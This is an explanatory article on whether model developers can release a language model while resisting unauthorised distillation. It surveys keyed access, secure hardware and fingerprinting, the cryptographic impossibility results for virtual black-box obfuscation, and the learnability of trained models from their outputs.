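# Can a model be released for use while resisting distillation? Obfuscation limits and keyed access

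## What it means to release a model and resist distillation

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies distil their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. Outsiders can also distil models they don't own, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing so. A developer may therefore want to let people run a model freely while keeping some of them from using it as a teacher. Cryptographers have long studied the related problem of how to share a working program without revealing its secrets, and their results answer part of the question. The rest depends on keys, hardware and what a provider can do about answers and accounts.

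A model of this sort consists of a fixed procedure for computation and a very large set of numbers, called weights. California's law on large AI developers was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The law's text, as posted on the legal site Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Training is the expensive search for good weights, and inference is running the finished model on a new input. During inference, a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token.

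### How a student learns from a teacher

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, traces distillation to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006. The name and usual form come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its weights, and proposed a more abstract view, that the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, the knowledge worth copying can be observed in the model's input-output behavior, and a second network can acquire it with fewer weights or quite different ones.

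Their test case was handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one, trained in the plain way on the correct labels, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the probabilities that the large one gave to each digit, it made 74. Those probabilities carry more than the answer. One handwritten 2 may get a chance of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 may get the reverse, which tells the student which 2s look like 3s. To make such tiny numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues softened them with a "temperature" T. If the network's raw score for digit i is z_i, its softened probability is

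exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. The digit experiment used T = 20.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, mostly because the student's bias towards the answer "3" was much too low. After the researchers raised that one number, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, having learned most of what it needed from the teacher's answers about other digits. They chose the new value to suit the test set, so the result slightly overstates how well the method works.

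Users of a commercial language model seldom get full probabilities. They get text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains what changes: with probabilities, the student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution at each token, while with text alone the target shrinks to the one token that the teacher happened to produce. Distillation then becomes ordinary fine-tuning, that is, further training of an existing model on examples. For a prompt q and a teacher's response made of tokens r_1, r_2 and so on, the student adjusts its weights to reduce

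−Σ_t log p(r_t | q, r_1, …, r_(t−1)),

where p is the student's own probability for the next token. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula and describes this form of distillation as widely adopted in practice.

In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on a small scale. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, problems from a university mathematics competition and collected its reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that such a model writes before its final answer. They then used the 594 traces that ended in a correct answer to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by training a set of added parameters about 0.15% of its size. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems not used in training, the student's score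 rose from 70.1% to 73.1%. The teacher scored 94.0%, so the student closed about an eighth of the gap. The student gained more on the competition itself, but that score includes problems it had trained on. Libon and colleagues point to models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers that perform well in mathematics and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost.

### Seeing the answers and holding the program

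Baral and colleagues had black-box access to DeepSeek-R1 over a network, meaning they could only submit inputs and see outputs. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) lists what someone with this access cannot see, including the weights, the training data and the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). Someone with white-box access holds the program or its weights and can inspect, alter and run them at will.

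Terms such as "white-box" vary somewhat in meaning between fields. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" only for an attacker who knows everything about a system, including its training data, and "gray-box" for one who has the weights but not the data. Papers on distillation sometimes use "white-box" to mean only that the student can see the teacher's probabilities. For model release, the important distinction is whether the user has the program.

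What it means to release a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines and answers users' queries. A released artefact is a program that contains the model in some protected form and runs on the user's own machine. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain that the user of a hosted model must send data to someone else and can't check whether the provider has filtered the input, altered the output or replaced the model. They also explain that a developer who publishes weights loses direct control over how people use them, and so loses the means of charging for use. They want an arrangement between the two, in which anyone may download and run a file but it gives good answers only with the owner's permission.

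*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that runs on mobile devices, lists privacy, speed and offline use as the benefits of releasing a model to run on phones. But the app must then include the model's structure, its trained weights, and extras such as the vocabulary. An attacker who controls the phone can take the model file apart or read the model from memory while it runs. Encrypting the stored file gives only limited protection, since the phone has to decrypt the weights somewhere to compute with them.

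### Two leaks

A released model can therefore leak in two ways. The program may reveal its weights, its structure and any secret key inside it. Its answers can also be used to train another model, no matter who receives them or how well the program hides its contents.

Distillation trains a new model on the teacher's answers and does not recover the teacher's weights. Someone who already has the weights has no need to distil. For *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) ran a developer's own training procedure twice and got two different networks, because the random starting point, the order of the data and the arithmetic of the graphics chips varied between runs. If the developer cannot reproduce the exact model by training again, a distiller working from the model's answers will not do so either.

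Most distillers would not mind if their copy differed from the original. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish accuracy, which is getting the task right, from fidelity, which is matching the original model even where it is wrong. A thief who wants to stop paying for a service needs accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone preparing another attack, who needs to know how this particular model behaves.

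Hasan measured how closely a student model matches its teacher's behaviour, using pairs of Qwen and Llama models and 5,000 prompts. Training on the teacher's responses raised the similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and the teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. Another language model then compared two answers to the same prompt and tried to pick out the teacher's. Its advantage over guessing fell from 0.158 before training to 0.081 after. The student was still recognisable, mainly by its style and formatting and on technical subjects, but these differences do little to help a developer worried about lost sales.

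Hosting a model keeps its program from leaking information to ordinary users, but its answers can still leak information. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code is hard to understand, also aims to protect the program. Even the strongest form cryptographers have defined guarantees only that the code reveals no more than black-box access would.

### Who is unauthorised

"Unauthorised use" can involve two kinds of user. A keyless user has no valid key or permission and should not be able to run the model at all. A keyholder is allowed to run it, but the terms may forbid distilling it.

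Suppose a developer sells a diagnostic model to a hospital. The developer encrypts the weights, installs the file on the hospital's server and gives the hospital the key. If a former contractor copies the file, the encryption prevents them from running the model without the key.

Now suppose that the hospital's own software team wants a model it need not pay for. The team runs the system as the licence allows, puts 10,000 case descriptions through it, saves the answers and trains a student on them. Nobody has broken the encryption. Nobody has even tried to, because the system decrypts the weights for every legitimate query and the team only wanted what came out. (The team might also try to read the decrypted weights out of the server's memory. That would be the leak through the program again, and better hardware might stop it. Better hardware would do nothing about the 10,000 answers.)

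Distillation by a keyholder is harder to prevent, because the forbidden training happens later and elsewhere. The model receives the same input whether a doctor asks a question about a patient or someone asks it to fill a training set. Hasan makes the general point that permitted distillation and theft use the same interface of prompts and responses. A key can control who gets answers, and perhaps how many, but not how people use them afterwards.

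### What the user holds

Developers can release a model's weights openly, require a key to run the model, or run it inside secure hardware. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek's models as examples of open weights. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) presents KeyObf, a keyed scheme in which a neural network does not run without a credential. When the authors bypassed the credential check in a test, the network gave invalid output. Secure hardware relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor meant to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, which covers running Gemini on a customer's premises, points readers to training material on protecting weights this way.

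| Arrangement | What the user holds | What the user needs to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights and structure, in readable form | A large enough computer |
| Obfuscated artefact | The whole program, rewritten to be hard to understand | A large enough computer |
| Keyed model | The whole program in protected form, plus a key or token if the owner has issued one | A valid key or token |
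| Secure hardware | A machine with encrypted weights, which the processor decrypts only inside its protected area | A suitable processor and the owner's approval |
| Hosted model | No part of the model, only an account | A connection and the provider's consent |

Developers can combine these arrangements, for instance by keeping a small but necessary part of a model in secure hardware and obfuscating the rest. Under every arrangement, a user who is allowed to run the model receives its answers.

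### What "resist" could mean

In cryptography, a system usually counts as resistant to an attack if any efficient attacker has only a very small probability of success. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cheng and colleagues give a definition of this kind for released models. The attacker receives the protected artefact, may inspect and alter all of it, and may obtain up to N authorised answers. The attacker must then produce a separate model that needs no permission, and wins if that model's output on a fresh input is close enough to the original's. The artefact is resistant if every attacker limited to time t has at most some small probability of winning. The definition needs the limit N because, as Cheng and colleagues prove, no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited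 authorised answers.

A company might ask only that copying its model cost more than training a comparable one independently. Libon and colleagues recommend this sort of yardstick, in which the attacker's budget reflects the next-best alternative. By this standard, even a defence that triples the price of a model's answers can be weak. If a distiller can save $50 million of training by buying $1 million worth of answers, tripling the price raises the bill to only $3 million. Libon and colleagues also ask anyone who claims that a defence works to state how many queries the attacker may make, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the interface accepts and returns, because the claim is hard to test without these details.

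Delaying distillation is a still weaker aim. Each query costs money and, as Jagielski and Papernot point out, adds to the risk that the provider will notice. Limits on each account slow the work further. Whether a delay of some months is worthwhile depends on how soon the teacher will be out of date, which differs a good deal between a general chatbot and, say, a specialised medical model.

Finally, a developer may give up on preventing copying and try to make it traceable instead. Some providers could watermark their outputs with a statistical pattern meant to help identify models trained on them. Cheng and colleagues instead identify copies of the released file itself. They train secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model so that an inspector can recognise it behind someone else's service. If a host leaves a fraction α of its queries unlicensed, the chance that it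 escapes n independent checks is (1 − α)^n. For a host that cheats on a tenth of its queries, 50 checks reduce that chance to about 0.5%. The penalty is money that the host has deposited in advance, so the scheme can deter companies that sign a licence but does very little to deter a distiller who never signed one.

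## Why no general method can hide everything inside a program

Obfuscation would be the most convenient way to protect a released model. The user would need no key, special processor or network connection, and the developer would not have to worry about anyone reading the weights. Programmers can already write code that people struggle to read. A winning entry in the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, which translates between text and Morse code, looks like a block of random punctuation. But a determined attacker has time and software tools, so cryptographers wanted a method with a proven guarantee, preferably one that worked on any program.

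Researchers had some reason to hope for a general method. Diffie and Hellman, who proposed public-key encryption in 1976, suggested that someone might build it by scrambling an ordinary encryption program and publishing the result. Anyone could then encrypt, but only the owner of the key could decrypt. Working out what a program does from its code is also very hard in general, so it seemed that the only useful thing to do with a program was to run it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) describes these hopes and then proves that no method can protect every program. A shorter version of the paper presented the main proof in 2001.

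### What an obfuscator must do

Barak and colleagues define an obfuscator as an algorithm O, which may make random choices, that takes a program C and produces a new program O(C). It must meet three requirements:

- Same function. O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- Modest slowdown. The size and running time of O(C) grow no faster than some fixed power of the original's.
- The virtual black-box (VBB) property. Anything an attacker can efficiently work out from O(C), someone could also efficiently work out with only black-box access to C.

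The limit on size matters because without it, an obfuscator could print a table of every input and its output. The table would reveal nothing else about the program, but for 128-bit inputs it would have 2^128 rows.

The VBB property needs a more exact statement. Let A be any efficient attacker that receives O(C) and outputs a single bit, which we can read as its answer to some yes-or-no question about C. Let S be a second efficient algorithm, called the simulator, which has only black-box access to C and knows how large C is. The property holds if for every A there is an S such that, for every program C,

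| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ α(|C|).

Here |C| is the size of C, S^C means that S has black-box access to C, and 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones that gives S the size. The function α must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as programs get larger. If some attacker can answer a question that no simulator can, the code has leaked information.

Barak and colleagues let the attacker output only one bit because allowing any string would make the definition trivially impossible to meet. The attacker could output O(C) itself, which is a working program, and no simulator could produce one for a function that is hard to learn from queries. The one-bit limit gives obfuscators the easiest test available, which makes an impossibility result as strong as possible.

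Some functions pass this test trivially. If an algorithm can learn C exactly from a modest number of queries, the obfuscator can run that algorithm and release the program it outputs, which reveals only what a black-box user could have found. A counterexample therefore needs a function that is hard to learn from queries.

### A pair of programs that no obfuscator can protect

Choose two secret strings, a and b, at random, each k bits long. Then write two small programs, here called Lock and Test:

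Lock(x) = b if x = a, and otherwise a string of k zeros.

Test(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and otherwise 0.

The input to Test is itself a program, P. Test runs P on the secret input a and checks whether the secret string b comes out. (Some programs never finish, so Test has to give up after a set number of steps. The limit on slowdown ensures that an obfuscated Lock finishes in time.)

Suppose an attacker holds obfuscated versions of both programs. The attacker can run the obfuscated Test on the code of the obfuscated Lock without understanding either one. Obfuscation doesn't change what a program computes, so the obfuscated Lock still turns a into b, and the obfuscated Test still outputs 1 exactly when the program it receives turns a into b. The result is therefore always 1, no matter how thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the code.

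Another program, Blank, returns k zeros on every input. The same procedure run on Blank gives 0, except in the one case out of 2^k where b is all zeros. The attacker can therefore tell Lock from Blank almost perfectly.

A person holding the code succeeds in one run, but a person with only black-box access must either guess a or send Test a program that happens to turn a into b, because Lock behaves exactly like Blank on every input except a. With 128-bit secrets, a single guess at a succeeds with probability 2^−128. After 2^40 guesses (about 1.1 trillion), the chance of having found a is at most 2^40 ÷ 2^128 = 2^−88. *CS 594*, a set of university lecture slides (Block, 2026), counts both kinds of lucky guess in a closely related construction and bounds the chance of success at 2q ÷ 2^k for q queries and k-bit secrets. For the same numbers, that bound is 2^−87, or about 6 in a billion billion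 billion.

This contradicts the VBB property. The attacker outputs 1 with probability 1 when the pair contains Lock and with probability close to 0 when it contains Blank. A simulator can hardly tell the two cases apart, so it outputs 1 with nearly the same probability p in both. Its probability therefore differs from the attacker's by about 1 − p for Lock and about p for Blank, and at least one of those differences is about a half or more.

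Barak and colleagues trace the failure to the difference between querying a function and holding a program for it. Queries give answers one at a time, whereas a program is a short, complete description of the function that its holder can give to another program as input. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015) make the same point in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* and note that the obstacle can disappear if part of the computation happens inside perfectly sealed hardware, since the user then has no complete description to pass on. They also prove that some functions remain impossible to protect even if the obfuscator and the obfuscated program can both consult a shared random function, which cryptographers often use as an idealised model of a hash function.

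### From two programs to one

An obfuscator normally has to protect one program, so the proof needs one more step. Barak and colleagues join the pair with a selector bit:

Both(0, x) = Lock(x) and Both(1, x) = Test(x).

Anyone who holds an obfuscated version of Both can set the selector to 0 to get a working Lock and to 1 to get a working Test, then run Test on Lock as before. Black-box access to Both is equivalent to black-box access to the two separate programs, so the odds of a lucky guess do not change.

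Block shortens the argument further. His program has a third secret, c. It returns b on input a, returns c if its input is a program that turns a into b, and returns nothing useful otherwise. Every working copy of this program turns a into b, so anyone who has a copy can run it on its own code and get c.

### Programs larger than their own input

The programs discussed so far accept inputs of any length. Cryptographers are also interested in circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates that take inputs of a fixed length. A neural network with a maximum input length is more like a circuit than a program with no limit on input length.

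The trick of feeding one part to the other fails for circuits. Suppose the combined circuit accepts 10,000 bits of input, and the obfuscator turns it into a circuit that takes a million bits to describe. The Lock half, which the attacker gets by fixing the selector bit, is about as large as the whole circuit, so it does not fit into the input of the Test half. Giving Test a longer input does not help, because that makes the whole circuit larger too.

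Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the attacker feed in the circuit one gate at a time, with encryption to keep a secret along the way. They replace Test with three functions that share a secret encryption key:

- Encrypt-a returns encryptions of the individual bits of a.
- Gate takes two encrypted bits and a logic operation such as AND. It decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result in encrypted form.
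- Check takes k encrypted bits and returns a if they decrypt to b.

The attacker first gets the encrypted bits of a, then works through the obfuscated Lock gate by gate, sending each gate's encrypted inputs to Gate. This computes Lock on a without revealing a. The attacker ends up with k encrypted bits that encode b, submits them to Check, and receives a. If the obfuscated Lock has a million gates, this takes about a million queries, each short enough to fit Gate's input.

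A black-box user can query the same three functions but can't learn anything about a from the encrypted bits. The user could also build circuits and run them through Gate, but no circuit would help unless it happened to output b, which the user can only guess.

Block's version of the circuit proof uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key, so the attacker can do the gate-by-gate work alone. Cryptographers did not have such a scheme in 2001, so Barak and colleagues built the helper function into the circuit.

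The construction needs a secure encryption scheme, which exists if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that some exist, but Barak and colleagues do not need this assumption to rule out obfuscators that run efficiently. Their argument uses a program that reveals one secret bit only to someone who supplies a long random string. An efficient obfuscator would hide that bit, so the process of obfuscating would itself be a one-way function. If efficient obfuscators for all circuits existed, one-way functions would therefore exist too, and the proof above would then show that such obfuscators do not exist. This contradiction means that efficient obfuscators for all circuits cannot exist, whether or not one-way functions do.

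### Weaker promises that also fail

Barak and colleagues also relaxed the definition in several ways. Most of the relaxed versions are also impossible to achieve in general, so the result is not just a consequence of asking for too much.

The obfuscator fails even if it has to work on only a small but noticeable share of the programs in question and hide just one chosen bit from one known attacker. If one-way functions exist, it fails even with unlimited running time. This is because the attack uses only the behaviour of the released program. Barak and colleagues also extend the attack to recover far more than one bit, by adding a piece to the circuit that returns a description of the rest on input *a*. An attacker who has found *a* can then rebuild the original source code exactly from any program that computes the same function, in time roughly proportional to the square of that program's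 running time.

A developer would probably accept a protected model that occasionally gave a different answer from the original, but general obfuscation remains impossible even when sufficiently rare errors are allowed. Barak and colleagues consider obfuscators whose output is correct on each input with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices. Their first attack can fail here because the obfuscated program's few errors could fall exactly where the attacker queries Gate. They therefore redesign Gate so that every query uses fresh random encryptions. That leaves only 64 kinds of query, since each of the two bits has two values and there are 16 logic operations. If the program errs with probability ε on any given query, concentrating the errors on one kind raises the error rate for that kind to at most 64ε, so the attack still succeeds when ε is small enough.

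This left open a looser kind of approximation, in which the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original on most random inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012) ruled this out in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* by constructing functions that no obfuscator can protect, even if the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original on slightly more than half of random inputs. Their proof assumes trapdoor permutations, a kind of one-way function that is easy to reverse with a secret. Assuming only one-way functions, they also ruled out obfuscated programs that never give a wrong answer but refuse to answer most of the time.

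Protecting only simple programs would not help much either. Barak and colleagues show that their counterexample fits into a class called TC0, assuming that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Circuits in TC0 have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and contain threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A threshold gate is much like the simplest kind of artificial neuron, so even an obfuscator that covered only shallow networks of such units would fail on some of them. Restricting the obfuscator to a class too weak to contain the counterexample gains little, because such a class is also too weak for much useful cryptography. Barak and colleagues suggest looking instead for particular kinds of function to protect.

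### Secret keys inside released programs

A keyed model may contain a secret, such as the key that decrypts its weights. Using a secure cipher does not guarantee that this key is safe, because the usual definitions of security for ciphers and signatures assume that the attacker sees only the algorithm's outputs. Barak and colleagues prove that a scheme can meet those definitions and still let anyone who holds a program that runs it recover the key.

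Their construction for digital signatures is short. A signature is a value that only the owner of a secret key can compute and that others can check. Take any secure signature scheme with secret key SK. Then take one of the unobfuscatable circuits described above, C, which has an associated secret string π(C) as long as the key. A black-box user cannot tell π(C) from random bits, but anyone with a program for C can compute it. The new scheme signs a message m with three values:

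(Sign_SK(m), C(m), SK ⊕ π(C)).

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit so that one masks the other. Someone who collects signatures gets ordinary signatures, black-box access to C, and a masked copy of the key. They cannot remove the mask, so the new scheme is as secure as the old one. Someone who holds any program that produces these signatures can recover C from it, compute π(C), and then recover SK. Barak and colleagues build similar examples for secret-key encryption, pseudorandom functions and message authentication codes. Pseudorandom functions are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Message authentication codes let two parties with a shared key check that nobody has altered a message.

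Although nobody would use these schemes in practice, they show that a proof of a cipher's ordinary security is not enough when a developer puts the key into software that others hold. The developer also needs a separate argument about that particular cipher and how the software implements it. The result does not show that standard ciphers fail in the same way. Public-key encryption avoids the problem because everyone may hold the encrypting program. A program that only verifies signatures also avoids it because it contains no secret key, although a user who can edit the program might still bypass the check.

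The same circuits defeat a strong form of software watermarking, in which the developer hides a mark in a program without changing anything it computes. An attacker can rebuild the original source code of these circuits, which removes the mark. This result doesn't cover the fingerprints that Cheng and colleagues train into a model, because those fingerprints change how the model answers certain secret questions.

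### Attackers who already know something

Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. Few people want to release a program that tests whether other programs contain its secret. In the early 2000s, researchers could therefore still hope that most useful programs could have VBB protection. In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that this was unlikely, because real attackers usually have other information too.

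They change the definition by giving the attacker and the simulator the same extra information, called auxiliary input. The simulator must then be able to learn from black-box access to the program anything the attacker can learn from the obfuscated program. In one of their examples, Alice wants her assistant Bob to read some of her encrypted mail. She gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key, so each is extra information about the other. Similarly, if a developer released an obfuscated model and later an obfuscated update with many of the same weights, each would be extra information about the other.

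One of Goldwasser and Kalai's results concerns filter functions, which take a puzzle x and a proposed solution w and return C(x) only if w solves x. The puzzles come from an NP-complete problem, which is one of the hardest problems whose solutions are still easy to check. They show that if C comes from a family of pseudorandom functions, or from many natural kinds of encryption or signature algorithm, no obfuscator can protect the resulting filters against attackers with extra information. This holds even if the extra information was fixed before the developer chose the secret key, and the proof relies on no unproven assumption. A filter function resembles a keyed model that gives good answers only in return for a valid token. But the theorem requires that nobody can predict C(x) from the values of C at other inputs, and a language model's answers to similar questions tend to resemble each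 other.

The other main result covers far more functions but leaves two possibilities open. It concerns functions with high pseudo-entropy, meaning roughly that the values at some list of inputs look too random to compress. For example, the values of a pseudorandom function with 128-bit outputs at 100,000 fixed inputs take up 12.8 million bits. A one-megabyte program has only 8 million bits, so programs of that size can reproduce only a tiny fraction of all possible lists. Someone with black-box access can look up all 100,000 values but cannot compress them into one megabyte, whereas someone with a one-megabyte obfuscated program for the function already has them in that form.

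An attacker can exploit this difference with a second program that reveals a secret bit only to someone who submits a small enough program that outputs the right values. This second program serves the same purpose as Test in the original proof, but the function under attack can now be ordinary. But the second program must hide its own bit, and Goldwasser and Kalai could not show that this was possible. They proved that, when the extra information may depend on the program under attack, an obfuscator must fail either on programs like the second one or on every family of functions with high pseudo-entropy.

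*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) uses witness encryption to hide the bit. Witness encryption locks a message so that anyone who knows a solution to a stated puzzle can open it. If it exists, no family with high pseudo-entropy can have VBB protection against attackers whose extra information depends on the program. Indistinguishability obfuscation is weaker than VBB and only makes it hard to tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that behave identically. If it exists, these families cannot have VBB protection even against attackers whose extra information does not depend on the program. Families with high pseudo-entropy include all pseudorandom functions and many ordinary encryption and signature schemes.

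When Bitansky and colleagues wrote, the evidence for indistinguishability obfuscation consisted of recent candidate constructions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions (2020)* has since provided better evidence that this weaker kind of obfuscation is possible, which strengthens the case against the stronger kind.

Bitansky and colleagues also show that protection against extra information is equivalent to having a single simulator that works for any attacker once it has the attacker's code. This guarantee is more useful than the original definition, which requires only that each attacker have a simulator, which might be impossible to find in practice. Under the same assumptions, functions with high pseudo-entropy cannot have this guarantee either.

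### What this means for a language model

No compiler can give every program VBB protection, under which the code reveals no more than the program's answers do. A company therefore cannot make every program as safe, in this sense, in a customer's hands as it would be on the company's own server. More computing time or a more elaborate scrambling method will not change this.

The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails on some program, but it does not show that a given language model is impossible to obfuscate. The programs in the proof contain a deliberate test for their own secret, which an ordinary trained model lacks. The results on extra information would cover a family of language models if someone showed that the models' answers had enough pseudo-entropy, but training does not aim to produce that property.

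Whether the theorem applies depends on which family of programs the obfuscator must protect. Suppose a developer wants an obfuscator for every network with a certain architecture, whatever its weights. If the architecture is flexible enough, some settings of the weights will compute the counterexample, so the theorem rules out VBB protection for the family as a whole. The trained models that developers want to sell may be a small and much better-behaved part of that family. A developer could try to prove security for those models alone, but would first have to define mathematically what they have in common.

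The lack of an impossibility proof for language models does not give developers a way to protect a model they want to release now. As of 2014, according to Bitansky and colleagues, researchers had VBB obfuscators for only a few restricted and mostly simple classes of program, and did not understand well which other programs could have them. However, VBB fails if even one bit leaks, and a developer may accept some leakage as long as the weights stay hidden. Barak and colleagues point out that weaker definitions of obfuscation could still be useful for protecting software.

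Password checks are the standard example of a narrow class of programs that can have VBB protection. A password check outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on everything else, and cryptographers have obfuscated it under various assumptions about which problems are hard. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for password checks with randomly chosen passwords also withstands attackers whose extra information is independent of the password. Lock, from the original proof, is nearly a password check but gives a longer output on the correct input, and the attack on it works only because the attacker also has Test.

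## Why perfect hiding would still leave the answers to learn from

Suppose someone did find a VBB obfuscator for trained language models, which the impossibility proofs do not rule out. A developer could then obfuscate a model, post the file online and let anyone run it, knowing that the code would teach them nothing extra. A user could still distil the model, for the following reasons:

1. An obfuscated program must give the same outputs as the original. Anyone who holds it can therefore choose an input, run the program and see the model's answer.
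2. The VBB property ensures that the code reveals nothing beyond what such answers reveal. This puts the holder in the same position as someone with black-box access.
3. Distillation needs only black-box access, because the student learns from answers.
4. Even a perfect obfuscator therefore leaves the holder free to distil the model.

The leak comes from step 1, which concerns whether the program works rather than how well it hides anything. A stricter definition of obfuscation would not prevent the leak, because a useful program has to give its answers to whoever runs it.

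*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) therefore treats obfuscated models released to the public, models behind a paid service, and secure inference as the same problem. In secure inference, a user with private data and an owner with a private model compute an answer together without showing each other the data or the model. The usual guarantee does not cover what the answer itself reveals about the model.

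The student may still perform poorly, because its success depends on how much the answers it has seen help it predict those it has not.

### Unlimited questions in private

A released program is in one respect worse for the developer than a hosted model. The provider of a hosted model can charge for each query, limit the number of queries per account, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who runs the program on their own machine pays only for hardware and electricity, and nobody else sees their queries.

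The hospital team in the earlier example wanted 10,000 answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long and the server produces 1,000 tokens a second across all the requests it handles at once, the job takes about 83 minutes. The same server could produce 172,800 answers in a day.

The developer still has some control over what the program outputs. An obfuscated program that outputs only text would hide its token probabilities, whereas open weights reveal them. But the developer must make this choice before release and cannot change it in copies already downloaded. A program that requires a new permission token for every input could restore a limit on queries, if users could not remove the check.

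### Learnable functions and pseudorandom ones

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls a class of functions efficiently learnable if an algorithm can identify any function in it with a number of queries and a running time that grow no faster than a fixed power of the function's size. Linear functions are a simple case. For example, a credit-scoring model might multiply each of 999 facts about an applicant by its own weight, then add the results and a constant. That model contains 1,000 unknown numbers, so anyone who gets exact scores for 1,000 suitable applicants can find them by solving 1,000 equations.

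If a function can be learned efficiently from its answers to queries, anyone can obfuscate it trivially by publishing what a learning algorithm would find. The result meets the virtual black-box (VBB) definition but protects nothing, because a user with only black-box access could have found everything in it.

A pseudorandom function is the opposite case, because its outputs look random to anyone without the key. A student trained on a million of its answers does no better than guessing on a new input, since a student that did better could be used to tell the outputs from random ones. If each output is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 2^128 attempts. Black-box access to such a function reveals almost nothing about its outputs on inputs that haven't been queried, so a VBB obfuscator for it would be very valuable.

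Bitansky and colleagues' impossibility results also cover pseudorandom functions, which nobody can learn from their answers. So obfuscation has proven limits for functions of this kind, while it is trivial for functions that anyone can learn from answers.

Being hard to learn exactly is not enough to protect a function either. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that some very simple classes can't be learned efficiently from queries alone, including singletons, the class that includes password checks. Finding a 128-bit password by guessing is hopeless, but a copy that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one of the 2^128 inputs. Most distillers would accept a copy of a language model with that error rate.

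### Where trained models lie

Neural networks include both extremes. The credit-scoring model is a network with no hidden layers. At the other end, someone could set the weights of a large network by hand so that it computes a pseudorandom function. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every network. But a developer can infer little from this about a network whose weights came from training.

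Carlini and colleagues compare trained networks with ciphers. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs cannot find the key, and it took them decades to learn how to do this well. Machine-learning engineers design networks to be accurate, so the researchers argue that it would be surprising if networks resisted such attacks by accident.

A language model can answer new questions because its answers follow patterns, and a student can learn many of those patterns from the answers. This applies less to isolated facts. A student that has seen the teacher give the birth dates of 1,000 minor politicians has learned very little about the birth date of another one. For predicting other facts of this kind, the teacher's answers are almost as unhelpful as those of a pseudorandom function, so the distiller has to ask for each fact or get it elsewhere.

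*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) expresses this idea of patterns mathematically. It uses a huge table with one row for each possible opening text and one column for each possible continuation followed by one more token. Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that last token, adjusted so that the entries average zero across the vocabulary. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums produce all the others. If the rank is low, the model's behaviour after one opening text can be calculated from its behaviour after others. Researchers had already found that the tables of many modern language models are close to low-rank ones. They had even generated a model's responses to some prompts by querying it only on unrelated prompts, which nobody could do with a pseudorandom function.

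Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with approximately low rank if it can get the probability of every possible next token after any text. They ran a simplified version on a very small model trained on children's stories, and it produced a model that writes readable but odd sentences, such as one in which a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

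The proof does not yet cover real language models. It requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, and found that it fell only as about 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as large.

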